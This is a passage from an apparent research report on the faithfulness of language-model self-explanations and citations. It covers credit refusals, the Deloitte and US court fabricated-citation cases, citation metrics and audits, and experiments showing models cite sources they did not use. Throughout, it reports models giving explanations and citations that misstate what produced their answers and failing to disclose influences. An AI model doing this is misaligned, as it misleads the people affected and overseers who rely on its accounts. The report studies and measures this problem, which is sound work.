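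In the first two uses at least, something or someone other than the model's self-explanation accounts for the decision, so it matters less whether the model can describe its own reasoning. But a person whom the model has already refused needs to know what actually counted against her. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept this, since they write that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation and that actionability is no substitute for faithfulness. We therefore still need a way to measure faithfulness, which their paper doesn't provide but Mayne's test does, although imperfectly.

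Actionability is still worth testing separately, because a true explanation may not help an applicant get approved. Arunkumar V points out that if an applicant has broken two rules, an explanation can correctly name one and omit the other, so fixing only the named one would not change the decision. A deployer can test for this by making the suggested change in the applicant's file and running the decision again. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, similarly concludes that no single metric is enough for every use.

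### Training models to explain themselves accurately

Ordinary training may already improve models' explanations of their decisions. Mayne and colleagues tested published versions of Olmo 3 from successive stages of its training. Its NSG stayed flat or fell while the model learned to predict text, then rose during the later training that turned it into an assistant.

One way to train for accuracy directly is to reward explanations that pass the prediction test. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, train models to write reasoning from which a second model can predict their answers to altered questions. *Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the same idea to explanations of a model's general behaviour. In its example, a model explains that it refuses a request if and only if the request contains the word "bomb". That would be a poor policy, but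 if the explanation is accurate, an auditor can use it to predict exactly where the model will go wrong.

A model can also be shown good explanations to imitate. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) builds these explanations by using a feature attribution method to find the most influential word in each input. The paper calls them "pseudo-faithful", which is fair, because they can only be as good as the attribution method, and different methods often give different results.

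The main difficulty is getting the improvement to carry over to new situations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of Hase and Potts's methods gained 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints but only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. A model can apparently learn to mention hints without learning to explain its decisions.

Karvonen and colleagues therefore collected causes that nobody had planted. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and had an investigating model look for odd behaviour and test possible causes by editing the prompt. For example, Gemma 3 27B wrongly described the output of a piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts because two variable names, "max" and "min", misled it. When the investigating model renamed them "a" and "b", the error occurred once in 30 attempts. Investigations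 like this cost one or two dollars each.

The researchers then trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved, including on prompts from a new source and on the hint test, which was not part of the training. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. So a model can learn to answer "Would you have decided differently if her income had been higher?" more reliably, but it is less clear that it can do the same for "Why did you refuse her?" The second question is harder because the model has to come up with the cause itself.

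Tools that interpret a model's internal activity don't solve the problem yet. Karvonen and colleagues gave a predictor three such tools, and none of them helped it predict the effect of an edit better than reading the conversation did.

### Changing the decision to fit the explanation

Most lenders can't retrain a commercial model, but Luo and colleagues offer a method that needs no access to the model's weights. The model first decides and explains its decision. A helper model lists the facts in the application that the explanation didn't give as reasons, and removes them. The original model decides again on the shortened application, without seeing its first answer, and the lender uses only this second decision and its explanation. For example, if the first explanation didn't mention the applicant's sex, the model makes the second decision without that information.

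With planted hints, this raised the score on a version of Matton's measure from 0.27 to 0.87 for one model and from 0.34 to 0.92 for another. The gains were smaller on questions about social groups, where the relevant facts are harder to separate. The score rose from 0.62 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B but hardly changed for Qwen3.5-9B. Qwen's explanations credited different facts each time, so the helper kept removing different ones.

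The method doesn't deal with explanations that cite irrelevant facts. It also treats facts as independent, although a first name or a career break can reveal an applicant's sex even after the word "female" is removed. It can also remove something the lender should have considered, just because the model didn't mention it.

### What a lender could tell the applicant

On this evidence, a lender shouldn't present a self-explanation as the reasons for a refusal. Both the US credit rules and the CJEU require an account of what actually produced the decision, and the lender can't know from reading a self-explanation whether it gives one. The lender also can't tell an applicant that her sex played no part just because the explanation didn't mention it. GPT-3.5's explanations for choosing the nurse never mentioned gender, even though gender influenced the choice.

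What the lender can do is treat the self-explanation as a list of suggestions to check. If it blames two missed payments, the lender can remove them from a copy of the application and run the model again, several times because the answers vary. It could then write something like this:

> We used a language model to assess your application 20 times, and it recommended refusal 19 times. When we removed the two missed payments on your file, it recommended approval 18 times out of 20. When we instead raised your income by £5,000, it still recommended refusal 18 times. If the record of missed payments is wrong, please tell us and we will correct it.

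Everything in this letter describes what the model did, and a regulator with access to the same model could repeat the runs. The letter may still be incomplete, because the lender tested only the factors it thought of. The lender can use the model's self-explanation to find more factors to test, but it should also test facts that the explanation leaves out, especially protected characteristics.

Twenty runs on one application can't reveal a bias of 3 percentage points. For that, the lender would need an audit like Arcuschin's on thousands of applications, repeated whenever it changes the model or the prompt. If that is too expensive, the lender can make the decision with a scoring model or a set of rules and use the language model only to word the letter. It would still have to check the letter, but could compare it with a record of how the decision was made.

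## Citations that do not exist or do not support the claim

An explanation is easier to check if it cites sources, provided that the sources exist and support the claims attributed to them. In 2025, a consulting firm and two US federal judges released documents that did not meet these conditions after staff used language models to help write them.

### Deloitte's report on welfare penalties

Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework uses an IT system to automate penalties, such as paused payments, for job-seekers who don't meet their obligations. In December 2024, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to check whether the system worked as intended. According to Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), the system contained more than 370 business rules that weren't consistently linked to any law or policy, so the department couldn't reliably show the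 legal basis for a penalty.

The first version of the report, dated 4 July 2025, had a similar problem in its own footnotes. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found multiple errors in it, according to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025). A journalist then sent the department two lists of errors, which appear in emails that the department later released:

- Five pages cited a book by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford about administrative justice in the welfare state. She confirmed that this book didn't exist, nor did another that the report attributed to her.
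- The report cited an article by Terry Carney under the wrong title and used it to support advice on modular system design. The real article argues against excessive conditions on welfare.
- The report quoted two sentences by "Justice Davis" from paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court orders in *Amato*, a case about welfare debts. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither the quotation nor those paragraphs.
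- The case number given for *Amato* belongs to an unrelated migration case.

Deloitte told the Department of Finance that its staff had used generative AI to complete and format citations and to summarise a legal case, and that this had probably contributed to the errors. The client had agreed to AI only for analysing computer code. According to a letter in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Documents released under FOI* (2025), Deloitte had broken its own policy on telling clients about AI. The letter includes a request that Deloitte repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11. The department later confirmed that Deloitte would repay it (*Deloitte to Compensate Albanese Government After Employing AI in $440,000 Report*). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

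The department had also missed a warning. Three days before the report's date, a department employee emailed Deloitte a list of problems that included broken links in 11 footnotes. The employee called them "formatting issues" in the email, which is in a second set of papers also titled *Documents Released Under FOI* (2025). Repairing the links wouldn't have exposed the invented books, because the footnotes that cited those books had no links.

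Deloitte issued a corrected version in September and stood by its findings. This is plausible for the findings about the software, which came from inspecting the code and interviewing staff, but harder to accept for legal arguments that relied on missing works, unless other sources support them. The new version's note on corrections doesn't mention AI, although Deloitte added to the methods section that it had used AI on the code, as agreed. The department's page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) shows that the report needed further corrections in February 2026.

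The Australian government has since changed the forms that agencies use to hire consultants. An agency must now state whether the consultant may use AI, and if so, the consultant must describe the planned use. A Department of Finance notice allows consultants to use only AI systems the agency has approved, and requires them to check the quality of the output and keep detailed records. The Department of Finance's *Management Advisory Services Panel for the Whole of Australia Government* (2026) also warns agencies that excluding AI could make projects slower and more expensive. In May 2026, the government was still adding similar clauses to its other standard contracts, according to the Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026).

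The Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador made a similar change after false citations turned up in two reports, one of them by Deloitte Canada. paNOW (2026) reported that bidders there must declare any planned use of AI, and that the province can audit it. With a declaration, the client knows the citations need checking, but someone still has to do it.

### Two withdrawn court orders

A court's opinion explains a decision to the people it affects, and lawyers in later cases can cite it. On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion refusing to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July, the company's lawyer wrote to the court about a series of errors. The opinion stated that judges in three earlier cases had denied motions to dismiss that they had actually granted. It also contained many quotations that weren't in the decisions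 it cited, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. Looking up the three cases in a database would have confirmed that they existed, but someone had to read them to find that their outcomes were misstated.

Neals withdrew the opinion the next day and filed a corrected one in August, Law360 reported. But shareholders suing another company, Outlook Therapeutics, had already cited the original. They withdrew the citation after the company's lawyers objected, according to *Judge Withdraws Opinion After Fabricated Quotes and Legal Errors Are Exposed* in Today's General Counsel.

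Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi issued a temporary restraining order on 20 July in a case brought by a teachers' federation and others. The defendants asked the court to clarify the order, and he replaced it three days later. MeriTalk's *Federal courts launch AI task force to draft new guidance* lists further errors across the two judges' orders, including parties who weren't in the case, misquoted statutes and quotations that the defendants denied.

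Both judges explained what happened in letters published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against a policy that he had given staff only verbally. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both offices normally review drafts several times and run them through a citation-checking tool, but in each case staff filed an early draft before either step. Citation-checking tools also use AI, so clerks are supposed to verify their results.

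Neals now has a written policy. Wingate has a second clerk review every draft, and his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final draft. Somebody has to find a case before printing it, and the reviewer then has the text available, though printing doesn't guarantee that anyone reads it.

In both cases, the other side's lawyers caught the errors. They knew the law and were paid to look. Someone who receives a benefit letter containing an invented rule probably doesn't know the law and has no one paid to check it.

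The federal courts had no binding national rule on judges' use of AI at the time, only voluntary interim guidance from July 2025. The guidance recommends that users independently verify everything AI produces and consider whether to disclose their use of it (Administrative Office of the US Courts, 2025). In September 2026, the judge who leads the courts' AI task force reported that it had prepared 30 recommendations, and more guidance may follow within a year (InternetUA, *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ*, 2026). Formal rules look less likely, as Overley (2026), in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, described officials in November as close to shelving a prominent rule-making project.

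### Four ways to produce a citation

A language model with no documents to work from writes a reference as it writes any other text, by predicting what is likely to come next. Crawford writes about the rule of law, and Federation Press has published her work, so a book by her on welfare from that publisher is a likely continuation, even though she never wrote one.

Retrieval-augmented generation reduces this risk because the model receives real documents. There are four common ways to get from those documents to a citation.

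Some systems have the model write citations as it writes the answer. The software numbers the retrieved passages, the model writes a number after each sentence, and the software turns that number into a link. If the software rejects numbers that match no passage, every cited source will exist. But the model generates the numbers the same way it generates words, and nothing in this step checks that the passage supports the sentence.

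Some systems add citations after the model has written its answer, by searching for a passage that matches each sentence. This method can add citations to any text, but the passage it finds may only be on the same topic and not support the claim. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) compared this method with citing during writing, using ChatGPT and a set of ambiguous factual questions. When the model received passages and cited them as it wrote, its citations fully supported about 74 per cent of its sentences. When it answered from memory and the software added the citations afterwards, the figure was about 27 per cent.

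People can make the same mistake by hand. The report for the Australian department cited a non-existent article by Carolyn Adams about social security. Deloitte suggested replacing it with a real article by Adams about the office of the Australian Information Commissioner. That article may have some bearing on the point, but Deloitte chose it after the sentence was written.

**Quotation before answering.** The model first selects the relevant passages and then writes each sentence from them. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) tested a version of this in *Attribute First, then Generate*. The citations pointed to short extracts instead of whole documents, and people needed much less time to check them. The model can misquote if it copies the passages itself, so software should compare them with the original.

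In some systems, the model only indicates which part of a supplied document it is citing, and ordinary software copies out the text. Anthropic's Citations feature, released in January 2025, works this way. It splits documents into sentences and returns the cited ones with their positions. The model can't invent the quotation, but it may still cite a sentence that doesn't support its claim, and the deployer may have supplied an outdated document.

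Although none of these methods would make an unsupported sentence true, the last two make it easier to catch, because the reader can compare one sentence with a short extract.

### Measuring support

To measure how often citations support their claims, researchers need a definition of support. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a widely used one in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement attributable to an identified source if an ordinary reader, knowing the context, would agree that the statement holds "according to this source". An answer can therefore be fully attributable to a leaflet that is wrong.

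Gao and colleagues built two measures on this idea for their benchmark, ALCE. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. Suppose a benefit agency's chatbot gives a claimant this answer about a missed appointment:

| Sentence | Source cited | Does it support the sentence? |
|---|---|---|
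| We can pause your payment if you miss an appointment without a good reason. | Rules on appointments | Yes |
| Illness is a good reason. | List of good reasons | Yes |
| | Office opening hours | No, irrelevant |
| You have five working days to tell us. | Rules on deadlines | Yes |
| A phone call is enough. | Rules on evidence | No, they require a doctor's note |

Three of the four sentences have full support. Of the five citations, one is irrelevant and another is attached to the unsupported sentence, which leaves three that count:

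$$\text{recall}=\frac{3}{4}=0.75\qquad\text{precision}=\frac{3}{5}=0.6$$

Some sentences need two sources. Suppose one document sets an earnings limit at half the minimum wage and another gives the minimum wage. A sentence that states the limit in euros needs both. ALCE therefore counts a citation as irrelevant only if it doesn't support the sentence alone *and* the other citations support the sentence just as well without it.

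Low recall means readers will find claims they can't verify, and low precision means they will waste time on useless sources. Researchers need to report both, because a chatbot could raise its precision by citing only its safest sentences. Neither measure reflects how much an error matters. The claimant who relies on the sentence about the phone call could lose her payment, but that sentence counts no more than the other three. The measures also don't show whether the system used the source to produce its answer.

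Gao and colleagues automated the judgment with a model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Its results matched human judgments fairly well on recall and less well on precision. On a set of open-ended questions from Reddit, about half the sentences from even the best systems lacked full support.

### Audits of deployed systems

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports the first large audit of products in public use. Human judges checked the citations in answers that Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat gave to 1,450 questions. On average, citations fully supported 51.5 per cent of sentences, and 74.5 per cent of citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

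Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) automated this kind of audit for medicine in *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*. Their system, SourceCheckup, splits a model's answer into separate statements, downloads the cited pages and uses a language model to check whether they support each statement. They ran it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50 to 90 per cent of answers were not fully supported. GPT-4o with web search was among the best, but about 30 per cent of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers were not fully supported.

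These last two figures also show that the errors were clustered. If unsupported statements were spread at random, only about a third of even three-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), not half. A deployer could catch many of the errors by holding back the worst answers. The automated judge's verdicts matched the consensus of a group of doctors 88 per cent of the time, which is good enough for comparing systems but not for confirming that a particular answer is supported.

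News organisations have tested whether AI tools cite the right article. In *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar (2025) gave eight search tools extracts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60 per cent of the queries wrongly. Of the 200 addresses from Grok 3, 154 led to error pages. The task is narrow, since few people ask a chatbot to identify an extract, but it has a definite right answer, so nobody has to judge whether a source supports a claim.

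In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC studied how AI assistants answer ordinary questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. They found serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, in 31 per cent of the answers. The figure was 72 per cent for Gemini and below 25 per cent for each of the others.

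The percentages from these audits aren't comparable, since some count sentences and others count whole answers, and a long answer has more chances to fail. The companies have also replaced most of the models tested. An agency that wants to know how its chatbot performs today would learn more by having someone check 200 of the chatbot's answers against the agency's rules.

### What to check before sending a citation

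After the errors in Deloitte's work became public, the Australian department's staff checked the footnotes one by one. The shorter of their two lists has 45 entries, and they marked 13 for review. Some had small faults, such as an old date or two authors with their first names swapped, but in four cases the staff couldn't find the source. Their notes are a useful guide to the four checks that a citation needs, partly because the staff missed some errors.

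**The source exists.** The author, title, date and publication all have to match the same work. The staff marked an article by Carney as accurate in both lists, although one list places it in the *Monash University Law Review* and the other in the *UNSW Law Journal Forum*. They had presumably checked only the title. Searching for the *Amato* reference by case number would also have found a real case, but it would have been the migration case.

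**The link opens.** Software can test this in bulk, but a working link may lead to the wrong document. One footnote cited a report by the Administrative Review Council but linked to one from the Ombudsman. The reader also needs to be able to open the source. The staff accepted several references to interview records "held on file", which is reasonable for an internal review. But a decision subject who receives a refusal letter can't check a source that only the deployer can see, so the deployer should quote the relevant part or send her a copy.

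To check that a source supports a claim, somebody has to read the cited passage alongside the sentence that cites it. The department's lists mostly record whether a source could be found and whether its details were right, so an "accurate" entry doesn't mean that the source supported Deloitte's argument. Software can confirm that a quotation appears word for word in the source, and a language model can pick out likely mismatches. A person should still read any passage that a decision depends on, because a one-word error, such as "denied" for "granted", can reverse the meaning.

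A citation can point to an outdated version of its source. The report cited the July 2014 version of the government's risk management policy, which the government had updated in November 2022. For a decision about a person, the right version is usually the one in force on the legally relevant date, which may be neither the newest nor the one in the search index. The deployer should store the version it used and print that version's date in the letter.

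An agency doesn't need to repeat all this work for every letter. If its chatbot can cite only a fixed collection of rules, staff can check once that each document exists and opens, and again whenever a rule changes. For each letter, they then need to check only whether the cited passages support the sentences that cite them. A citation that a rule engine attaches to a calculation step needs even less work, because its wording doesn't change from one claimant to the next.

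A source can also change after someone has cited it. The CorMedix opinion existed, and the shareholders in the Outlook case may well have described it correctly, but the judge then withdrew it. An agency that stores the sources for each decision can find everyone whose letter cited a withdrawn rule and write to them again.

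## Citations to sources the system did not use

A citation can pass all of these checks and still misrepresent where the answer came from. Suppose a benefit agency's chatbot tells a claimant that she has five working days to explain a missed appointment, and cites the agency's rules on deadlines, which do give five days. She would see the same sentence and link whether the model took the figure from the rules or recalled it from training and then attached a document that matched.

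*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the source supports the statement. To be faithful as well, the source must have had a causal effect on the statement. Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalisation for when a model answers from memory and then finds a source that fits. In their example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the search returns one document that names Berlin as the capital and another that praises Berlin's nightlife. A model that already knows the answer may cite the first document, which is correct but unfaithful. It may also cite the second just because the word "Berlin" appears there, which is neither correct nor faithful. They would prefer that a model cite nothing when it answers from memory.

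Citations that a system adds after writing its answer are unfaithful by design. If the system has access to the documents while it writes, its citations may be faithful, but someone has to test whether they are.

### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They took a short phrase from one of its answers, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different document and asked the question again. The added phrase was no reason to cite that document, but when the new answer repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document for it in 12 per cent of cases if the document came from an unrelated search, and in 57 per cent if it was relevant but previously uncited.

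Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. When asked who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but now cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still available. On three sets of questions with Wikipedia passages, 9 to 15 per cent of citations changed in this way. On a fourth set, which used web pages, only 3 per cent did.

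The researchers also measured how often the model would have cited the doctored passage without the added words. This baseline matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. If we count any citation of such a passage, the baseline is 100 per cent, because the researchers chose passages that the model had cited. The rate after planting is 79 to 90 per cent, so it isn't evidence that planting makes the model cite these passages more often.

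These tests show that a model often picks its citations by matching words, but they don't show where it got the answer. The model may well have read Ledger's name in the article about him and then cited the wrong passage. Khan and Bhuyan also concede that the doctored passage contains the words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

### Changing a date in the documents

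Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested where the answer itself came from. They found a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the model's answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. A model that then gives the false value took it from the passages, while one that repeats the original value took it from memory.

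For a question about who plays Snowman in the film *Smokey and the Bandit*, the researchers changed the film's date in the passages from 1977 to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still dated the film to 1977 and cited three of the passages, none of which now contained that year. In another case, they changed the first iPhone's release year to 1967, and the model gave the release date as 29 June 1967, an absurd answer with a faithful citation.

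The researchers asked each of six open models 800 factual questions. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values it learns in training.

| Model | Claims from memory | Remembered claims with a citation | Retrieved claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
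| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

Between 1.2 and 15.7 per cent of the claims that the test could classify came from the model's memory. Larger Qwen models generally relied on memory more, though Llama-3.1-8B did so more than a Qwen model nearly twice its size. The last two columns show that the models cited sources for remembered claims almost exactly as often as for retrieved ones, except for the two smallest models, which often ignored the citation format. A reader can therefore tell almost nothing about where a claim came from by whether it has a citation.

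The first version of the experiment gave much higher rates because the researchers had edited the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029, and a model that answered 2016 could have read it in the title. After the researchers edited the titles too and dropped cases where the question contained the value, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent. The correction roughly halved the rates on average for the three models they tested both ways with these questions.

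The rates also depend on how far the researchers moved the date:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (the standard test) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model behaves sensibly when it rejects a date shifted by 150 years, so the larger changes partly measure how well it detects implausible dates. The smallest change gives the fairest estimate. In about a quarter of the standard cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave the date in the passages, then its own, and noted that the source looked wrong. The researchers counted these answers as retrieved because they reported the passage's date. Such answers are probably the best ones for a reader.

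The same thing can happen at an agency without any experiment, because rules change after a model's training ends. Suppose the earnings limit for a benefit rises from €1,000 to €1,050. If the model writes €1,000 from memory and links to the new rule, the citation is both unfaithful and incorrect. We can't tell from the test how often this would happen, because it covered mostly dates from Wikipedia. Models rely less on memory for facts they haven't learned well, so the rate may be lower for an obscure local rule than for a famous national one.

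### Why checking the source doesn't reveal the problem

Software that checks citations usually tests whether the source supports the claim. If the model produced the right deadline from its training and then found the document that contains it, the source does support the claim, and even a perfect checker would approve the citation.

Abbas and colleagues found that four automatic checkers were no better than chance at telling remembered claims from retrieved ones. They attribute this to post-rationalisation, but their experiment doesn't quite show that. The edited passages contradicted the remembered dates, so a careful reader would have caught these citations. Yet one checker gave remembered claims from Qwen2.5-7B a higher average support score than retrieved claims (0.329 against 0.214). This is evidence that the checkers were weak. No support check can work when the source agrees with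 the claim, but that follows from logic and doesn't need the experiment.

Comparing the model's output probabilities with and without the documents works better. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Let $v$ be the value in question, $q$ the question plus the answer up to that point, and $C$ the documents. One version of the signal is

$$\Delta=\log p(v\mid q,C)-\log p(v\mid q)$$

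Suppose the model gives "five" a probability of 0.9 with the documents. If the probability without them is 0.001, $\Delta$ is about 6.8, so the documents made a large difference. If it is already 0.5 without them, $\Delta$ is only about 0.6, and the claim is more likely to come from memory.

Given one remembered and one retrieved claim, software using the best signals of this kind identified the remembered one about 79 per cent of the time, averaged over the six models, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But the researchers had told the software which value to examine. When it had to find the suspicious number in an answer itself, its success rate on Qwen2.5-7B fell from 76 to 67 per cent.

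The main difficulty is that the signal measures whether the model could produce a value without any documents, not whether it used the documents in its answer. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without documents for 220 of its claims, but for 191 of these it still followed the edited passage. A warning based on this signal would therefore be wrong most of the time. In the experiment, at most 45 per cent of warnings were right on any model.

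Whether that is good enough depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing an unfaithful citation is $c$ times as bad as a false alarm, warnings are worthwhile only when the share of correct ones exceeds $1/(1+c)$. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent, which no model reached. If a miss is three times as bad, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, and warnings then reduce the weighted total of mistakes by 32 per cent for Qwen2.5-14B but by no more than 7 per cent for any other model. An agency might accept a 3:1 ratio, but it would also need access to the model's probabilities, and the leading commercial models don't provide everything this method needs.

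### What triggers a citation inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B for the parts that make it cite. They gave the model a question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, once with a document that answers it and once with an irrelevant one. In the first case the model tends to follow its answer with a bracket that opens a citation, and in the second with a full stop. The researchers then copied the internal signals of one component at a time from one run into the other, to see which of them changed the model's preference. This technique is called activation patching.

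Citing depended on many components working together, so a citation was easy to disrupt and hard to produce. The process began with a match between names. An early layer processed "Uganda" in the document and passed the result to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the signal at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or remove the citation, although the question was worded the same in both runs. The signals at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most decisive.

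If the model cited a document because it had used it, we would expect the answer to play a larger role. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run in parallel with answering and depend on shortcuts such as shared names. That would also explain why four words could move the Heath Ledger citation. But they didn't trace how the model produces its answers, so they can't rule out that the two processes overlap. They also studied one model, mostly with one short document at a time.

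They could make the model cite more or less often by strengthening or weakening the components they had found. Strengthening the components moderately restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations, and weakening some of them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted ones. With several documents, where the model had to cite exactly the right set, strengthening the components raised its success rate only from 0.1 to 2.4 per cent. These changes don't make a citation faithful, because a stronger tendency to cite doesn't make the answer depend more on the source.

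### Training for correct answers

Developers now train some models to search for information by rewarding them when their final answer is right. This training might also teach the models to rely on what they find. Khan and Bhuyan used the planted phrases described above to compare three of these search agents with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model all three were trained from.

The agents' citations were no more faithful than the original model's. On the Wikipedia question set with the most familiar questions, planted words moved 14.0 per cent of the original model's citations and 12.8, 14.1 and 14.7 per cent of the agents'. The only statistically significant change was on the web pages, where one agent did worse by 3 percentage points. An improvement of 7 points or more would probably have shown up, but the experiment could have missed a smaller one. The researchers also gave every model the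 same five passages, so the agents couldn't search for themselves as they had in training.

The result makes sense, because the agents received the full reward whichever source they cited. In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in such agents' reasoning. They used a language model to judge whether each step of reasoning properly used the information just retrieved. On questions that combine several documents, one leading agent used the information properly only 56 per cent of the time. Adding rewards for faithful reasoning improved this without lowering accuracy. Khan and Bhuyan propose a similar reward for citations that would penalise a model whenever its citation follows a planted phrase, but they haven't tested it.

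### Measuring and rewarding use of a source

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) measures how much each sentence in the documents affected the answer, instead of asking the model for citations. It removes random sets of sentences and measures how likely the model is to give the same answer each time. It then fits a simple formula that scores each sentence by its effect on the answer. Most answers depend on only a few sentences, so 32 of these trials were enough for one set of documents with 98 sentences. If the model misread a sentence, the method can identify it, whereas a search for supporting evidence would find nothing.

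Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, turned the same idea into a reward for models that write their own citations. A good citation should be necessary, so that removing the cited text makes the statement less likely, and sufficient, so that the cited text alone keeps it likely. For a statement $r$, documents $C$ and cited sentences $E$, they add the two measures:

$$\underbrace{\log\frac{p(r\mid C)}{p(r\mid C\setminus E)}}_{\text{necessity}}+\underbrace{\log\frac{p(r\mid E)}{p(r\mid C)}}_{\text{sufficiency}}=\log\frac{p(r\mid E)}{p(r\mid C\setminus E)}$$

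Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.5 with all the documents, 0.05 without the cited sentence and 0.4 with that sentence alone. The reward is log(0.4/0.05), or about 2.1. If the model had already learned the fact in training, the probability might stay at 0.45 without the sentence, and no citation would get a high reward. But when the system chooses among several candidate citations, it picks the one with the highest reward, even if that reward is tiny.

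SelfCite raised a standard citation score by up to 5.3 points. That score measures whether the cited text supports the claim, so the gain doesn't show that the citations became more faithful. When Abbas and colleagues ran ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B, it was no better than chance at distinguishing claims drawn from the model's memory from claims drawn from retrieved text. Their versions of SelfCite's two measures did only slightly to moderately better. Removing a passage has little effect on the output if another passage, or the model's memory, provides the same fact.

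A newer method trains the model to disclose what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) give a model a question and a piece of information, such as a retrieved passage or a user's suggestion, and ask it to end its answer with a line naming anything it relied on. They then ask the question four times without the information. If the model almost never gives the same answer in those trials, the information influenced the original answer. The researchers correct the last line accordingly and train the model on the corrected version.

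They score the disclosures by averaging how often the model credits influential information and how often it correctly leaves other information uncredited. Guessing scores 0.50. Training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.49 to 0.86 for user suggestions, and from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 for unfamiliar passages that argue for a wrong answer. Across all types of information except those passages, about one disclosure in six was still wrong, so the researchers recommend using the method alongside reruns in high-stakes settings.

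### Are leading models any better?

The models in these citation experiments are mostly small, and Command R+ is old. Zhou and colleagues also tested eleven leading models with suggestions from users, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They tested eight of these models with notes in the deployer's instructions as well, but none of the eleven with retrieved documents.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it was influential | Credited it when it was not |
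|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% |

The suggestions rarely changed these models' answers, but when they did, most of the models usually did not disclose this. The experiment does not show whether the opposite error, presenting a remembered fact as retrieved, is more or less common.

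Two other papers offer indirect evidence about how models use documents. In *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), GPT-5.5 gave the most relevant answers to scientific questions but scored only 0.417 for how well the cited documents supported them, compared with 0.758 for a system designed to correct its citations. The score doesn't measure where the answers came from, but the model's memory is a likely source of relevant statements that aren't in the cited documents. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet accurately reported only 66.7 per cent of documents whose claims conflicted with its own position. When the model reasoned first, the figure fell to 10.3 per cent, often because it treated the document as a parody or a thought experiment.

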